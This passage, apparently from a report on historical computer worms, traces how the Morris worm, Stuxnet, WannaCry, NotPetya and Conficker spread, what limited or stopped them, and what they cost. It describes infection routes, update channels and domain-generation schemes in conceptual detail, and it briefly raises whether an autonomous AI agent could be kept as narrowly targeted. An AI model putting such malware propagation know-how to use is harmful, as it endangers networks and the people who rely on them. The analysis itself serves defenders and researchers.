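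Sites outside this circle did less well. Researchers at the Los Alamos laboratory received conflicting advice about fixes and had no Unix expert on site to choose between them. Eichin and Rochlis found that government and commercial sites lagged behind the universities. An informal network like this could hardly have coped with the hundreds of thousands of machines that Code Red infected.

The defenders also faced a program that nobody was improving. The worm had no working command channel, so Morris could not send it new methods after people blocked the old ones. Someone else might have released an improved version. The MIT and Berkeley teams had reconstructed the source code by Friday morning but decided not to publish it, because anyone could easily have added a destructive line or two and released the result. They were willing to explain how the worm worked, since writing a new one from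 a description takes far more skill.

### CERT and the ruling on intent

The experts who met on 8 November recommended a permanent centre to handle such emergencies, but nobody set one up until after another incident three weeks later. On 29 November an intruder broke into a Milnet machine through the Arpanet, and officials again cut the links between the two networks. Two days of confusion followed, which the Defense Communications Agency made worse by trying to pass off the disconnection as a test. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, then founded the Computer Emergency Response Team, later called the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University.

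CERT took reports of attacks and coordinated the response. At first it covered only the Arpanet and Milnet, and its staff hoped that other networks would form similar teams. Spafford worried that separate teams might struggle to work together or even become rivals. GAO thought such centres were useful but insufficient, because no organisation was responsible for the internet as a whole. It recommended that a group drawn from several federal agencies set security policy for the entire network.

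Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law that had not yet been applied to a worm. The relevant section applied to anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused losses of at least $1,000. A jury found him guilty, making him the first person convicted under the Act. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

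On appeal, Morris argued that the government also had to prove he had intended the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that "intentionally" applied to the access, not the damage. The judges reasoned that Congress had chosen the word to protect people who enter a computer by mistake, which Morris had not done. He also argued that he had merely exceeded his authorisation, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court rejected this because he had used flaws in the mail and finger programs, and guessed passwords, to get into computers where he had no account.

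On that reading of the law, a person who deliberately sent a worm into other people's computers was liable for the damage even if the worm did far more than they had planned. Congress amended the Act in 1996 to clarify which offences require intent.

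## Stuxnet: a targeted weapon that infected machines worldwide

Stuxnet's developers wanted to damage a single uranium enrichment plant, at Natanz in Iran, but by September 2010 the worm was on about 100,000 computers. They had prepared far more carefully than Robert Morris. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), based on interviews with unnamed officials, reported that the United States and Israel developed the worm together and tested it on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered. When the article was published, the US government had never admitted using such weapons.

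Natanz enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, which in those years stood in groups of 164. Small industrial computers called controllers run the motors and valves. Engineers program the controllers from ordinary Windows computers with Step 7, software from the German company Siemens. The plant had no connection to the internet.

### Getting into a disconnected plant

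The attackers relied on people to carry the worm inside. *Stuxnet Dossier*, a February 2011 analysis by the security company Symantec, describes several routes. Engineers often use USB drives to move files to computers that are not on a network, and Stuxnet copied itself onto drives that people plugged into infected machines. From March 2010 it used a flaw in how Windows handled shortcuts, so viewing a drive's contents was enough to run the worm. It also hid in Step 7 project files and spread between computers on the same local network.

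Many of the people who carried Stuxnet were probably contractors who didn't know they had it. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) points out that contractors had weaker security than the plant but could connect their laptops and drives to its most critical systems. Ralph Langner is a German specialist in industrial control systems whose team worked out much of what the payload did.

The most important computers could not receive commands over the internet, so every copy of Stuxnet carried everything needed for the sabotage. Copies on the same local network also compared version numbers, and the older copy replaced itself with the newer one. An update could therefore reach a computer with no internet access through another infected computer on the same network.

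Stuxnet's developers, rather than the software itself, adapted how it spread. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes a version that was already circulating in November 2007 and spread only through infected Step 7 projects. The developers added more aggressive methods of spreading in 2009 and 2010. Langner suspects that they had lost direct access to the people who could take the worm into the plant, or that they now needed to reach equipment that other firms had installed.

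### How the payload recognised its target

On each Windows computer, Stuxnet looked for the Siemens software. If the computer was connected to a controller, the worm checked the controller's model and the equipment it ran. The payload used in 2009 and 2010 required at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of electric motors, from a manufacturer in Finland or one in Tehran.

The payload then monitored the motors before acting. They had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz (cycles per second). Langner gives the centrifuges' normal speed as 63,000 revolutions per minute, or 1,050 per second, which is well inside that range. Symantec calculated that the payload needed almost 13 days of such readings, and it then waited another two hours.

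The payload ran the centrifuges at 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up to speed. Either change in speed could break a rotor. Meanwhile, the payload suspended the plant's own control program, so a display of motor speeds would have kept showing the last normal values.

The earlier version attacked the valves instead, to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It matched Natanz even more closely, because its attack code used the plant's own numbers, 16 to 21, for a set of pressure sensors.

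On computers that failed these checks, the payload stayed inactive, but the worm still copied itself, hid its files and reported to its operators. The security writer Bruce Schneier said that if Stuxnet doesn't find the Siemens software, "it does nothing", which is true only of the sabotage.

### How many computers it infected

Each infected computer that could reach the internet sent its name, its addresses and some other details to one of two command servers. Symantec began monitoring this traffic on 20 July 2010. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. The infected computers used over 40,000 internet addresses in more than 155 countries, so counting addresses alone would have missed more than half of the computers.

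The count leaves out every infected computer that had no internet connection, including the kind the attackers most wanted to reach. It also became less reliable for Iran on about 22 August, when new Iranian infections disappeared from the data. Symantec thought this was because Iran had blocked the connections, not because the spread had stopped. Both gaps suggest that the true total was higher and that Iran's share may have been too. *Stuxnet* (2014), by the security company Kaspersky, mentions "hundreds of thousands" of computers but doesn't explain where the figure comes from.

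Separate figures from the antivirus company ESET also showed mostly Iranian infections. According to a SecurityWeek commentary on those figures, Stuxnet was tiny compared with Conficker, another worm of the period, and detections had peaked early and fallen steeply by September.

### The limits in the code

Stuxnet's authors included several restrictions on its spread, and most of them seem to have worked as written without containing the worm.

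| Limit | What the code did | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| USB cap | Deleted the worm from a drive once that drive had infected three computers | Apparently, but the worm kept spreading |
| Local spread | Tried only computers on the same network, never random internet addresses | Yes, but those networks extended across borders |
| Expiry date | Blocked new infections after 24 June 2012 | Symantec found the check in the code but wrote before the date |
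| Target checks | Kept the payload inactive on other equipment | Yes, as far as anyone has reported |

Stuxnet let each USB drive infect up to three computers, a cap too high to keep the average below one new infection per infected machine. An infected computer could also put the worm on several drives. In Symantec's records, one drive reached this cap at an Iranian company on 11 May 2010, infecting three computers within about five hours.

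Langner explains how a worm confined to local networks could spread far beyond Natanz through contractors and remote access. A contractor's infected laptop goes from Natanz to another client, perhaps a cement plant, and infects the network there. Other contractors at the plant carry the worm to their own clients. Eventually someone connects to an infected office by remote access, which makes a distant computer part of the local network, and the worm spreads to another continent.

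The expiry date is harder to assess. Symantec could show that the program checked it against the computer's clock, so a machine with the wrong date might have remained open to infection. A passage quoted in emptywheel's blog post *Stuxnet* puts the expiry date in 2009 and claims that such controls failed. The versions that spread worldwide had the 2012 date, so the passage may refer to an earlier version or be wrong.

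The attackers could not use any of these limits to recall the worm. Sanger reports that President Obama asked his advisers in the summer of 2010, "Should we shut this thing down?", and decided to continue. Langner argues that the attackers couldn't have shut it down, because Stuxnet had no way to disable its code on an infected controller. They could have stopped sending out new attacks. Symantec found an uninstall routine for the Windows part of the worm, so the attackers could perhaps have removed it from computers that still contacted the command servers. They lost that option in Iran when the country blocked the servers in August.

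### Did it escape from Natanz?

In Sanger's account, Stuxnet was never supposed to leave the plant's machines. Officials told Obama that an error in a new version had let it spread from the centrifuge controls to an engineer's computer. The engineer later connected that computer to the internet, and the worm did not detect that it was outside the plant. One of the briefers suspected that the Israelis had modified the code, though Sanger says it was unclear who had introduced the error. In an interview for WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger said he and his colleagues had first assumed that the worm spread on the internet before it reached the plant, but they "had it backward".

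Sanger spoke to participants over 18 months, and their accounts are the best available source on what the president heard. But they described a technical failure anonymously and from memory, and some had a reason to blame a partner.

Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added that machine's name, network and time of infection to a log inside the new copy, so a captured copy contains the route it took. Symantec collected 3,280 copies and used them to trace about 12,000 infections to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. According to Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014), Symantec's Liam O'Murchu concluded that every infection had begun outside Natanz.

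Kaspersky identified the five organisations. Four supplied industrial automation, and the fifth was probably Kala Electric, which made Iran's centrifuges. The first infection Kaspersky traced was at an engineering company in Isfahan, in June 2009, about 12 hours after the attackers had compiled that version. Kaspersky thinks this was too quick for someone to have delivered it on a USB drive, so the attackers probably used another method.

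The worldwide outbreak started at Behpajooh, another automation company in Isfahan, on 23 March 2010. A month later the worm spread from there to a network that Kaspersky believes belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which does business with dozens of other companies. By July this branch had reached computers in Russia and Belarus.

Langner also objects to the escape story on technical grounds. An infected controller held only Stuxnet's payload, not the code that spreads the worm, so it could not have infected a computer connected to it.

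The logs cover only about an eighth of the infections that Symantec counted, so they can't prove that no copy ever left Natanz. A contractor could have carried one out on a laptop. But the logs explain how the worm spread around the world without a leak from the plant, and Langner's objection rules out the particular leak that the officials described, so their story is probably wrong.

A change in Stuxnet's code may well have contributed to the outbreak. The March 2010 version, the first to use the Windows shortcut flaw, caused 69% of the infections that Symantec traced. But the change can't be the whole explanation, because the almost identical April version spread much less. Chance probably mattered as well, since one copy reached a steelmaker with a great many business partners.

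Even if the worm spread as designed, the attackers may not have expected it to spread so widely. Langner, replying to Sanger's article, called the worldwide spread a "non-anticipated side effect of a design feature". But in his 2013 paper he wrote that the attackers had clearly anticipated and accepted it, since Stuxnet reported the machines it infected. That inference seems too strong, because these reports would have helped the attackers find contractors and hidden nuclear sites even if they expected only a few hundred infections. Kaspersky blames "certain errors or design flaws" for the wider spread, but the route it traced required no error.

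### Runaway spread and runaway damage

Stuxnet spread far beyond the plant its creators wanted to damage, but the physical damage did not spread with it. Kaspersky says the worm passed through home and office computers without visible harm.

The damage at Natanz is uncertain. Sanger's sources said that one attack temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running, and the Obama administration estimated internally that the programme had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Some experts inside and outside the government doubted that estimate. Langner cautions that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had another cause. He also thinks the attackers held back, wearing the centrifuges out gradually so that Iranian engineers would blame themselves.

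Runaway spread and runaway damage are therefore separate failures. The Morris worm did damage even though it had no destructive payload. Stuxnet infected more computers than the Morris worm but disrupted far fewer, mainly because its payload could do only one thing, to one kind of equipment. The later NotPetya malware was aimed at Ukraine but did enormous damage outside it.

The narrow payload did not fully protect other computers, because the command channel let the operators run any program on any infected computer that was online, even one that had nothing to do with centrifuges. Symantec saw no sign that they sent any programs this way, and defenders later redirected the two domain names that the worm used. But while the channel worked, the owners of those computers also depended on the operators' restraint.

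To write a narrow payload, an author must also know the target in detail and decide in advance what the program will do there. An AI agent that works out its own actions on each machine would be this narrow only if someone had restricted it, and the restrictions would have to hold on machines its author had never seen.

### Exposure and reuse

Stuxnet's consequences went beyond broken equipment. The worm's discovery exposed a secret operation and gave anyone who obtained a copy a worked example of industrial sabotage. If its creators wanted neither outcome, both count as unintended effects.

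Stuxnet's wide spread may not have led to its discovery. The Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported the worm in June 2010. *Another Stuxnet Post* (Schneier, 2012) reproduces a comment saying that the company found it on computers it supported in Iran, not because it was circulating widely. But the methods that made Stuxnet spread also made it conspicuous. Langner notes that the 2007 version looked much like an ordinary Siemens project file, while the later one used so many unusual exploits that any antivirus researcher would want a closer look. Its developers also left the old valve attack in the later version, switched off. Langner thinks researchers might never have found the earlier attack otherwise.

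Stuxnet's exposure also helped defenders of Windows computers. Microsoft fixed the shortcut flaw on 2 August 2010 and a printing flaw six weeks later. People other than the attackers already knew of both flaws. Other malware had used the shortcut flaw in 2008, and a magazine had published the printing flaw in 2009.

The industrial side is harder to repair because Stuxnet mostly used legitimate features of the Siemens controllers, which a manufacturer can't remove with a quick patch. Langner concedes that building Stuxnet took a state's resources, including a test plant with real uranium gas, but he expects imitators to choose easier targets, such as power stations, which use standard equipment in many places. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* quotes his prediction that developers will package such attacks into tools that need far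 less skill to use.

Langner also suspects that the attackers may have partly welcomed exposure. They took a greater risk of detection with the later version, and he speculates that somebody may have seen a benefit in showing the world what the United States could do. He admits that nobody knows whether this was intended. Sanger, by contrast, reports that Obama repeatedly worried that any acknowledgement of such weapons would help other countries, terrorists or hackers justify their own attacks.

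Stuxnet's built-in limits could not prevent others from reusing its code. The expiry date and the check for the right centrifuges restrict only the copies that carry them, and anyone who takes the code apart can leave them out of a new program.

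## WannaCry and NotPetya: how two worms of 2017 spread, and what stopped them

WannaCry and NotPetya struck about six weeks apart in 2017, and both used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and then lost. EternalBlue attacked a flaw in an old Windows file-sharing protocol. It gave an attacker full control of a computer over the network, without a password or a click from the user.

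Halstead and Righetti cite reporting that NSA analysts spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, and they estimate that the work cost between $100,000 and $1 million. The agency used the exploit secretly for at least five years. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it along with other NSA tools, failed to sell the collection at auction, and released the exploit for free in April 2017. The exploit was the hardest part of a worm to make, so anyone who could write the rest could now build one.

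Microsoft had already written a patch. Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021) say in *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study, that somebody reportedly tipped off the company before the leak. Microsoft released the patch for newer versions of Windows in March, giving users at least eight weeks to install it before WannaCry and more than fourteen before NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti give one to two months for both worms, which is too short for NotPetya. Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP and released a patch for it only after WannaCry struck.

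### WannaCry in English hospitals

WannaCry, which came from North Korea, started spreading on Friday 12 May. It encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom, and used EternalBlue to reach other machines inside the same organisation and across the internet. Halstead and Righetti report about 230,000 infections in the first seven or eight hours. Steinberg and colleagues give a top speed of 10,000 computers an hour, which would allow at most 80,000 in eight hours, so one of the figures must be wrong.

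WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts that run hospitals and related services in England, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending. The worm locked staff out of computers at 34 of those trusts and at 595 family doctors' practices. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

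NHS England counted 6,912 appointments cancelled because of WannaCry. The often-reported figure of about 19,000 is an estimate that adds follow-up appointments at the normal rate. Nobody counted cancelled family doctor appointments or diverted ambulances. Trusts reported no harm to patients, but at least 139 people with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled.

The other 46 affected trusts reported disruption but no infection. Some shared systems with an infected trust, and others had shut down their own email and computers because they had received no central advice. Those without email couldn't receive the advice when it came. Sites that cut off their mail during the 1988 Morris worm outbreak had made the same mistake.

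Every infected NHS organisation was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available. NHS Digital, the service's computing body, had sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April, but it couldn't force trusts to act. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

Some trusts had no patch to install. About 5% of NHS equipment still used Windows XP, including some scanners that only the supplier could update. The National Audit Office adds that trusts could have kept the worm out even without patching, by managing the firewalls between their networks and the internet.

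### The domain that stopped WannaCry

Before encrypting anything, each new copy of WannaCry tried to contact a web address with a long nonsense name, and quit if it got a response. Nobody owned the domain at first, so every copy carried on. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, noticed the name and registered it for a small fee about seven hours into the outbreak, without realising that this would stop the worm.

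The domain then worked as a sinkhole, a server that defenders run to receive connections from infected computers. Halstead and Righetti cite the security company Kryptos Logic's claim that the kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. The number of computers it protected must be smaller, because the worm could infect an unpatched machine repeatedly.

The kill switch helped the NHS. Of the 34 trusts locked out by the worm, 29 were in two regions hit early in the day. Between 15 May and mid-September, NHS bodies found another 92 organisations that had not been locked out but whose computers had contacted the domain. Some of these contacts may have come from security staff testing the domain, but other organisations probably had the worm and escaped encryption only because Hutchins had registered it.

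Registering the kill-switch domain didn't recover files the worm had already encrypted, and it didn't patch or clean any machines. Copies that couldn't reach the domain still encrypted files. Some firewall operators and internet providers may have blocked the domain, presumably because it looked malicious, and so exposed the computers they meant to protect. WannaCry infections continued for years.

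Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why the check was there. Halstead and Righetti suggest that the group may have wanted some control over the spread. That would explain why they left the domain unregistered, since registering it would stop the worm. But this was careless, because anyone who examined the program could register the domain themselves.

Malware analysts have often suggested instead that the check was meant to hinder analysis. They study malware on isolated machines that may answer any web request, so a response from a domain that doesn't exist would reveal such a machine. Checking a new random domain each time would have worked better for this purpose, without giving outsiders a switch that worked on every copy.

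Hutchins has also said that the code shows signs that the worm got out slightly earlier than its authors intended. Another fault fits this idea, since the program could not match a payment to the computer it was for, so the attackers could not tell whose files to release. The check may therefore have been something the authors meant to finish or remove. They almost certainly did not want a stranger to be able to halt the worm on its first day, so the defenders were lucky that the kill switch existed.

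### NotPetya and the stolen passwords

NotPetya struck on 27 June. In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed Russia for it, as Meyer reported in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (2018). The suspected attackers worked for the GRU, a Russian military intelligence agency.

The NotPetya attackers got in through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax-filing program that about a million businesses used, some 80% of those in the country. Steinberg and colleagues describe how the attackers reportedly stole an employee's password at the company that made M.E.Doc and exploited a server that nobody had updated for four years. They then hid back doors in the program's updates. Installing updates promptly is normally good advice, but customers who installed these gave the attackers a way to deliver NotPetya.

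Once inside a network, NotPetya spread to unpatched machines using EternalBlue and to patched ones using Mimikatz, a tool that the French programmer Benjamin Delpy had written to show Microsoft a weakness in Windows. Windows kept users' encrypted passwords and the key to decrypt them in memory so that people didn't have to log in repeatedly, and Mimikatz could read both. If an administrator had logged in to an infected computer, the worm could use that person's password to enter every other machine the administrator was allowed to manage.

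One weak machine could therefore expose a well-patched network. Even a network with no unpatched machines was at risk if it had M.E.Doc, because the back door had already let the attackers in. In the earlier calculation about worms with several ways in, each machine's safety depended only on its own patches, but against NotPetya it also depended on which other computers the machine's administrators had used.

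NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but it was built to destroy data, and paying could not recover the files. It also spread extremely fast. Halstead and Righetti collect reports that it infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and 70% of those at the post office, even though staff there tried to shut them down.

This speed is one reason NotPetya's outbreak ended so quickly inside each network, since the worm soon had few machines left to infect. NotPetya also made each host's whole disk unusable, so the computer could no longer start or spread the worm. WannaCry encrypted mainly documents and left Windows running, which let an infected computer go on attacking others. In the growth model, NotPetya's payload produced a high removal rate, γ, but only after each copy had had time to spread. Because NotPetya didn't search the internet for new victims, it couldn't spread further once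 a network was down.

### How Maersk rebuilt its network

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity in 2017. It used M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa because it paid taxes in Ukraine. Its internal network had few barriers between countries, so NotPetya could spread from that office to the rest of the company within minutes.

Maersk executives had warned before the attack about outdated systems and the lack of internal barriers, according to Steinberg and colleagues, who draw heavily on the journalist Andy Greenberg's reporting. The company had planned and budgeted for a redesign, but nobody carried it out. The redesign did not count towards the targets that determined senior IT managers' pay.

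Maersk staff took about two hours to disconnect the company's global network, and by then it was too late. At 17 of its 76 ports, cranes couldn't load or unload ships, and lorries queued outside. The booking system was down too, so after some days employees started taking orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts.

Maersk set up a recovery centre in Britain, where up to 600 people worked at a time. They found backups for most individual servers, but not for the domain controllers, about 150 machines that held the map of the network and the rules about who could use what. The company had relied on these machines to back one another up, which works if one or two fail, but NotPetya had wiped every one it could reach.

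After calling hundreds of colleagues around the world, the recovery team found one intact domain controller at an office in Ghana. A power cut had disconnected it before the worm arrived. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and gave it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain.

With the copy of its domain controller data that survived in Ghana, Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, though full recovery took nearly two months. Jim Hagemann Snabe of Maersk put the cost at $250–300 million, which some of its staff reportedly thought too low. Without the Ghanaian machine, the company would presumably still have recovered, but much more slowly, because it had the money, consultants and hundreds of IT staff to rebuild the computers but no other copy of that data.

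### Was the damage abroad an error?

About three-quarters of NotPetya infections were in Ukraine, but most of the documented financial losses were elsewhere. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva write in *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a post for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that the attack "inadvertently spread beyond its original target". Halstead and Righetti likewise call the harm abroad collateral, and say the attackers designed the worm to damage Ukrainian systems.

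NotPetya's design gives this view some support. Its authors could easily have caused damage everywhere by using EternalBlue to spread from one organisation to another across the internet, as WannaCry had just done. Instead, they used the exploit only inside networks and chose a way in that was specific to Ukraine.

Steinberg and colleagues think the attackers also meant to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. Their argument is mostly about motive, but the choice of M.E.Doc fits it well. Anyone who filed taxes in Ukraine, including foreign companies, might use the program, and the attackers must have known that.

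NotPetya also hit Rosneft and Gazprom, two of Russia's largest state-controlled companies. This is evidence against the view that the attack was a carefully aimed punishment of foreigners, though the attackers may have considered the damage to Russian companies acceptable.

Most likely, the attackers expected to damage foreign firms' Ukrainian offices and took little care over what happened next. An intelligence agency would know that a multinational's offices share a network. Years earlier, Stuxnet's payload had checked where it was before doing anything, yet NotPetya's ran in Maersk's ports around the world. If it had any geographical limit, the limit didn't work. The attackers may still have been surprised that one office could bring down a global company, so they may have knowingly taken the risk without intending damage on that scale.

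### What the two worms cost

| Worm | Estimated cost | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | $10 billion | White House assessment |
| NotPetya | $9.1 billion | Losses of eight foreign companies and their customers |
| NotPetya | $2.6 billion | Ukraine's loss per infection, adjusted for incomes elsewhere |
| WannaCry | at most $4 billion | NotPetya's cost per infection, applied to 230,000 computers |
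| WannaCry | $1 billion | Costs to English hospitals, scaled up to the world |

The $9.1 billion estimate has the clearest method. It comes from *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), a study of how the losses spread through supply chains. According to Halstead and Righetti, the economists first added up the losses that eight companies outside Ukraine had reported, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared those companies' customers with similar firms that had no supplier among the victims, and found a further loss of $7.3 billion. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more, as one would expect if the attack was the cause.

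A few large companies account for nearly all the direct losses from NotPetya. Steinberg and colleagues put the losses at $870 million for the drug company Merck, $400 million for FedEx and almost $190 million for the snack maker Mondelēz. Including Maersk's losses, the total is about $1.7 billion.

The total could be too high, because a sale that one firm loses may go to a rival or happen later. Halstead and Righetti describe the $7.3 billion as lost revenue, while the study's abstract refers to profits. If the figure is revenue, the true loss would be smaller, since a firm that sells less also spends less on supplies.

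The figure could also be too low. It leaves out governments and every Ukrainian company, and it counts losses to customers but not to suppliers. Suppliers also suffer when an affected firm buys less from them, as Gofman (2020) points out in *Pirates without Borders*, a set of comments on an early version of the study. Halstead and Righetti calculate that including Ukraine and adjusting for inflation would bring the total to about $17 billion, but they settle on roughly $10 billion.

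The lower estimate for NotPetya uses the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5% of its GDP. It also uses a figure of 500,000 infections, which comes from one anonymous expert's experience at several large companies. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary".

The evidence for WannaCry's cost is worse. One study put the cost to English hospitals at £5.9 million, and the health department later estimated £92 million for the NHS. Scaling these figures up by the NHS's share of the world economy gives a global cost of $4.4 billion to $68 billion, but the NHS was one of the worst-hit known victims, so it is a poor basis for a global estimate. Halstead and Righetti prefer about $1 billion, with $4 billion as the top of the credible range, and say they have little confidence in either figure. The evidence supports little more than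 saying that WannaCry cost a few billion dollars at most.

### Could worse versions have cost $100 billion?

Halstead and Righetti argue that small changes to either worm could have raised the damage to around $100 billion in 2017. They reach this figure in four ways.

In their simplest scenario, Halstead and Righetti remove WannaCry's kill switch and let the worm keep spreading. They assume that infections would have gone on doubling every 1.2 hours, that no computer had the patch, and that damage rises in proportion to infections. Two more hours would have brought the cost to $6 billion, and thirteen more to $3.9 trillion. They consider the higher figures implausible.

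The assumed growth rate doesn't fit the start of the outbreak. At one doubling every 1.2 hours, a single infected machine would need about 21 hours to become 230,000, but WannaCry took seven or eight. Either the attackers started with thousands of machines, or the worm spread faster at first and had already slowed down, in which case the projection is too high.

The projections also don't allow for a shrinking supply of targets. After thirteen hours they put the worm on 444 million computers, but only about 400 million ran a version of Windows that it could attack. The S-shaped growth curve gives about 205 million. After ten hours the difference is much smaller, with 63 million on the S-shaped curve and 78 million in the projections, so correcting the curve doesn't bring the damage close to $100 billion.

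The number of computers the worm could reach matters more. The 400 million include machines already patched, and many more behind firewalls, which the worm could reach only through another computer on the same network. Hutchins registered the domain on Friday evening in Britain, when people in Europe were switching off their office computers for the weekend, and administrators had two days to prepare for Monday.

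Two other estimates extrapolate from NotPetya's damage in Ukraine. If the whole world had lost 0.5% of its GDP, the loss would have been $408 billion. If the worm had destroyed 5% of the world's computers, the share a Ukrainian official said it destroyed in Ukraine, replacing them would have cost $25 billion, according to Halstead and Righetti. However, their inputs (100 million computers at $500 each) give $50 billion.

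Both calculations assume that attackers could have got into the rest of the world as easily as they got into Ukraine. In Ukraine, one compromised tax program gave them access to perhaps 80% of businesses, but no tax program is used that widely across the world. Halstead and Righetti suggest that NotPetya could have used EternalBlue to spread across the internet instead. By late June, more machines would have been patched or protected by firewalls than when WannaCry spread. However, a single exposed machine could have been enough to lose a whole company, because NotPetya would have used stolen passwords to spread to the company's other machines.

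The remaining estimate comes from the insurer Lloyd's, which in 2019 modelled a hypothetical ransomware worm and put the damage at $85–193 billion. In the mildest of its three scenarios, the worm encrypts about 30 million computers, at about $2,800 each. Halstead and Righetti use this work to moderate their own larger figures. But the worm Lloyd's modelled, unlike WannaCry, arrives by email and needs an employee to open it. The infection rates also rest largely on expert judgement.

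To cause $100 billion in losses, a worm would have to infect about 36 million computers at Lloyd's cost per machine, or 11 million at the cost Halstead and Righetti use in their WannaCry projection. The ILOVEYOU worm reportedly reached 50 million in 2000, so infections on that scale are possible. The cost per machine is harder to defend at that scale, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to stop work, and losing the rest adds less to the damage. The $100 billion is a reasonable guess at a bad case, but the four ways of reaching it don't confirm one another, because each depends on a different doubtful assumption.

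The estimate is also for 2017. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 user infected by WannaCry, and security software has since become better at detecting a machine that suddenly attacks others on its network. For a worm released today, Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion.

### What stopped each worm

Patches made WannaCry's outbreak smaller before it began, by removing machines from its reach, but they could not have ended it in an afternoon. The kill switch did that. Patches became important again over the weekend, when NHS staff worked overtime to prevent a second wave. By Sunday evening 44% of English family doctors' practices had the necessary updates. (Some had presumably installed them before the attack, so this doesn't show how fast people were patching.)

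Patching was still urgent because the switch protected only against copies that contained the check. Anyone able to alter the program could have removed the check and released the worm again, but patched machines would have been safe from that version too.

NotPetya's design limited its spread more than patches did, because the worm couldn't search for targets beyond the network it was in and wrecked the machines it ran on. Disconnecting computers saved some of them, but Maersk took two hours to disconnect its network, which was far too slow against a worm that needed only minutes to spread. A power cut in Ghana helped Maersk recover but did not limit the spread.

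Neither worm changed its methods during the outbreak. NotPetya could spread to patched computers because its developers had built in a second method before release, which used stolen administrator passwords. It would have failed against a network with the patches installed and its administrators' passwords protected.

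## Conficker: the campaign to cut a worm off from its authors

Unlike the two worms of 2017, Conficker kept changing after its release. It appeared on Windows computers in November 2008 and went through five versions in under five months. Its authors could send new code to machines it had already infected, which they used to get round one defence after another. A loose alliance of companies, researchers and internet administrators, later called the Conficker Working Group, tried to block these updates.

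The worm got in through a flaw in a Windows service that Microsoft had patched four weeks before the worm appeared. In January 2009 about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch, according to an estimate by the security firm Qualys cited in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study based on interviews with 15 of the defenders. Infections were densest in countries where many people used pirated copies of Windows and seldom updated them.

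### How infected machines found their orders

Conficker's authors programmed infected computers to compute a changing list of domain names and check them for orders, so that defenders could not cut off the worm by seizing a single address. The rule that produces the list is called a domain-generation algorithm.

Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, took the program apart at the research institute SRI International and worked out how it generated domain names. Each copy of version A first got the date from a large website such as Google or Yahoo, so it used the right day even if the computer's clock was wrong. It used a formula to turn the date into random-looking numbers, converted those into strings of letters, and added one of five endings, such as .com or .info. The same date always gave the same result, so every copy computed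 the same 250 names. Each copy tried all of them every three hours.

The worm's authors could compute the list too. To send an update, they only had to register one of the day's names and put a file there, and nearly every infected machine online would find it within hours. Defenders who seized that name afterwards would gain little, because the next day's list was different.

Symantec pointed out that most of the names were unregistered, so anybody who worked out the rule could register one and take over the botnet. To prevent this, the worm's authors signed their updates with a secret key. Each copy of the worm carried a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one, and discarded any file that failed the check. This kept out rival criminals. It also stopped defenders who owned a name from sending out a program to remove the worm, though they could still count the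 machines that contacted it.

### Version B and the first 500 names a day

Version A used an online database that matched internet addresses to countries to help it choose and attack targets. Early on, the database's owner moved it, which hampered the worm, whether or not the owner intended it. Version B, which appeared on 29 December, carried its own copy of the database.

Version B also spread in two new ways. It tried over 240 common passwords on shared folders, and it copied itself to USB drives, disguised as the option to open the folder and view its files. It computed a different set of 250 names, with eight possible endings, and shut down some antivirus programs.

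Researchers had started registering a few of the names to see how many infected machines would contact them. A small company, Support Intelligence, registered 500 names a day at its own expense, which matches the 250 for each of the two versions. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye had used the same method against a spam botnet called Srizbi, but FireEye ran short of money after about two weeks and the operators regained control of the botnet.

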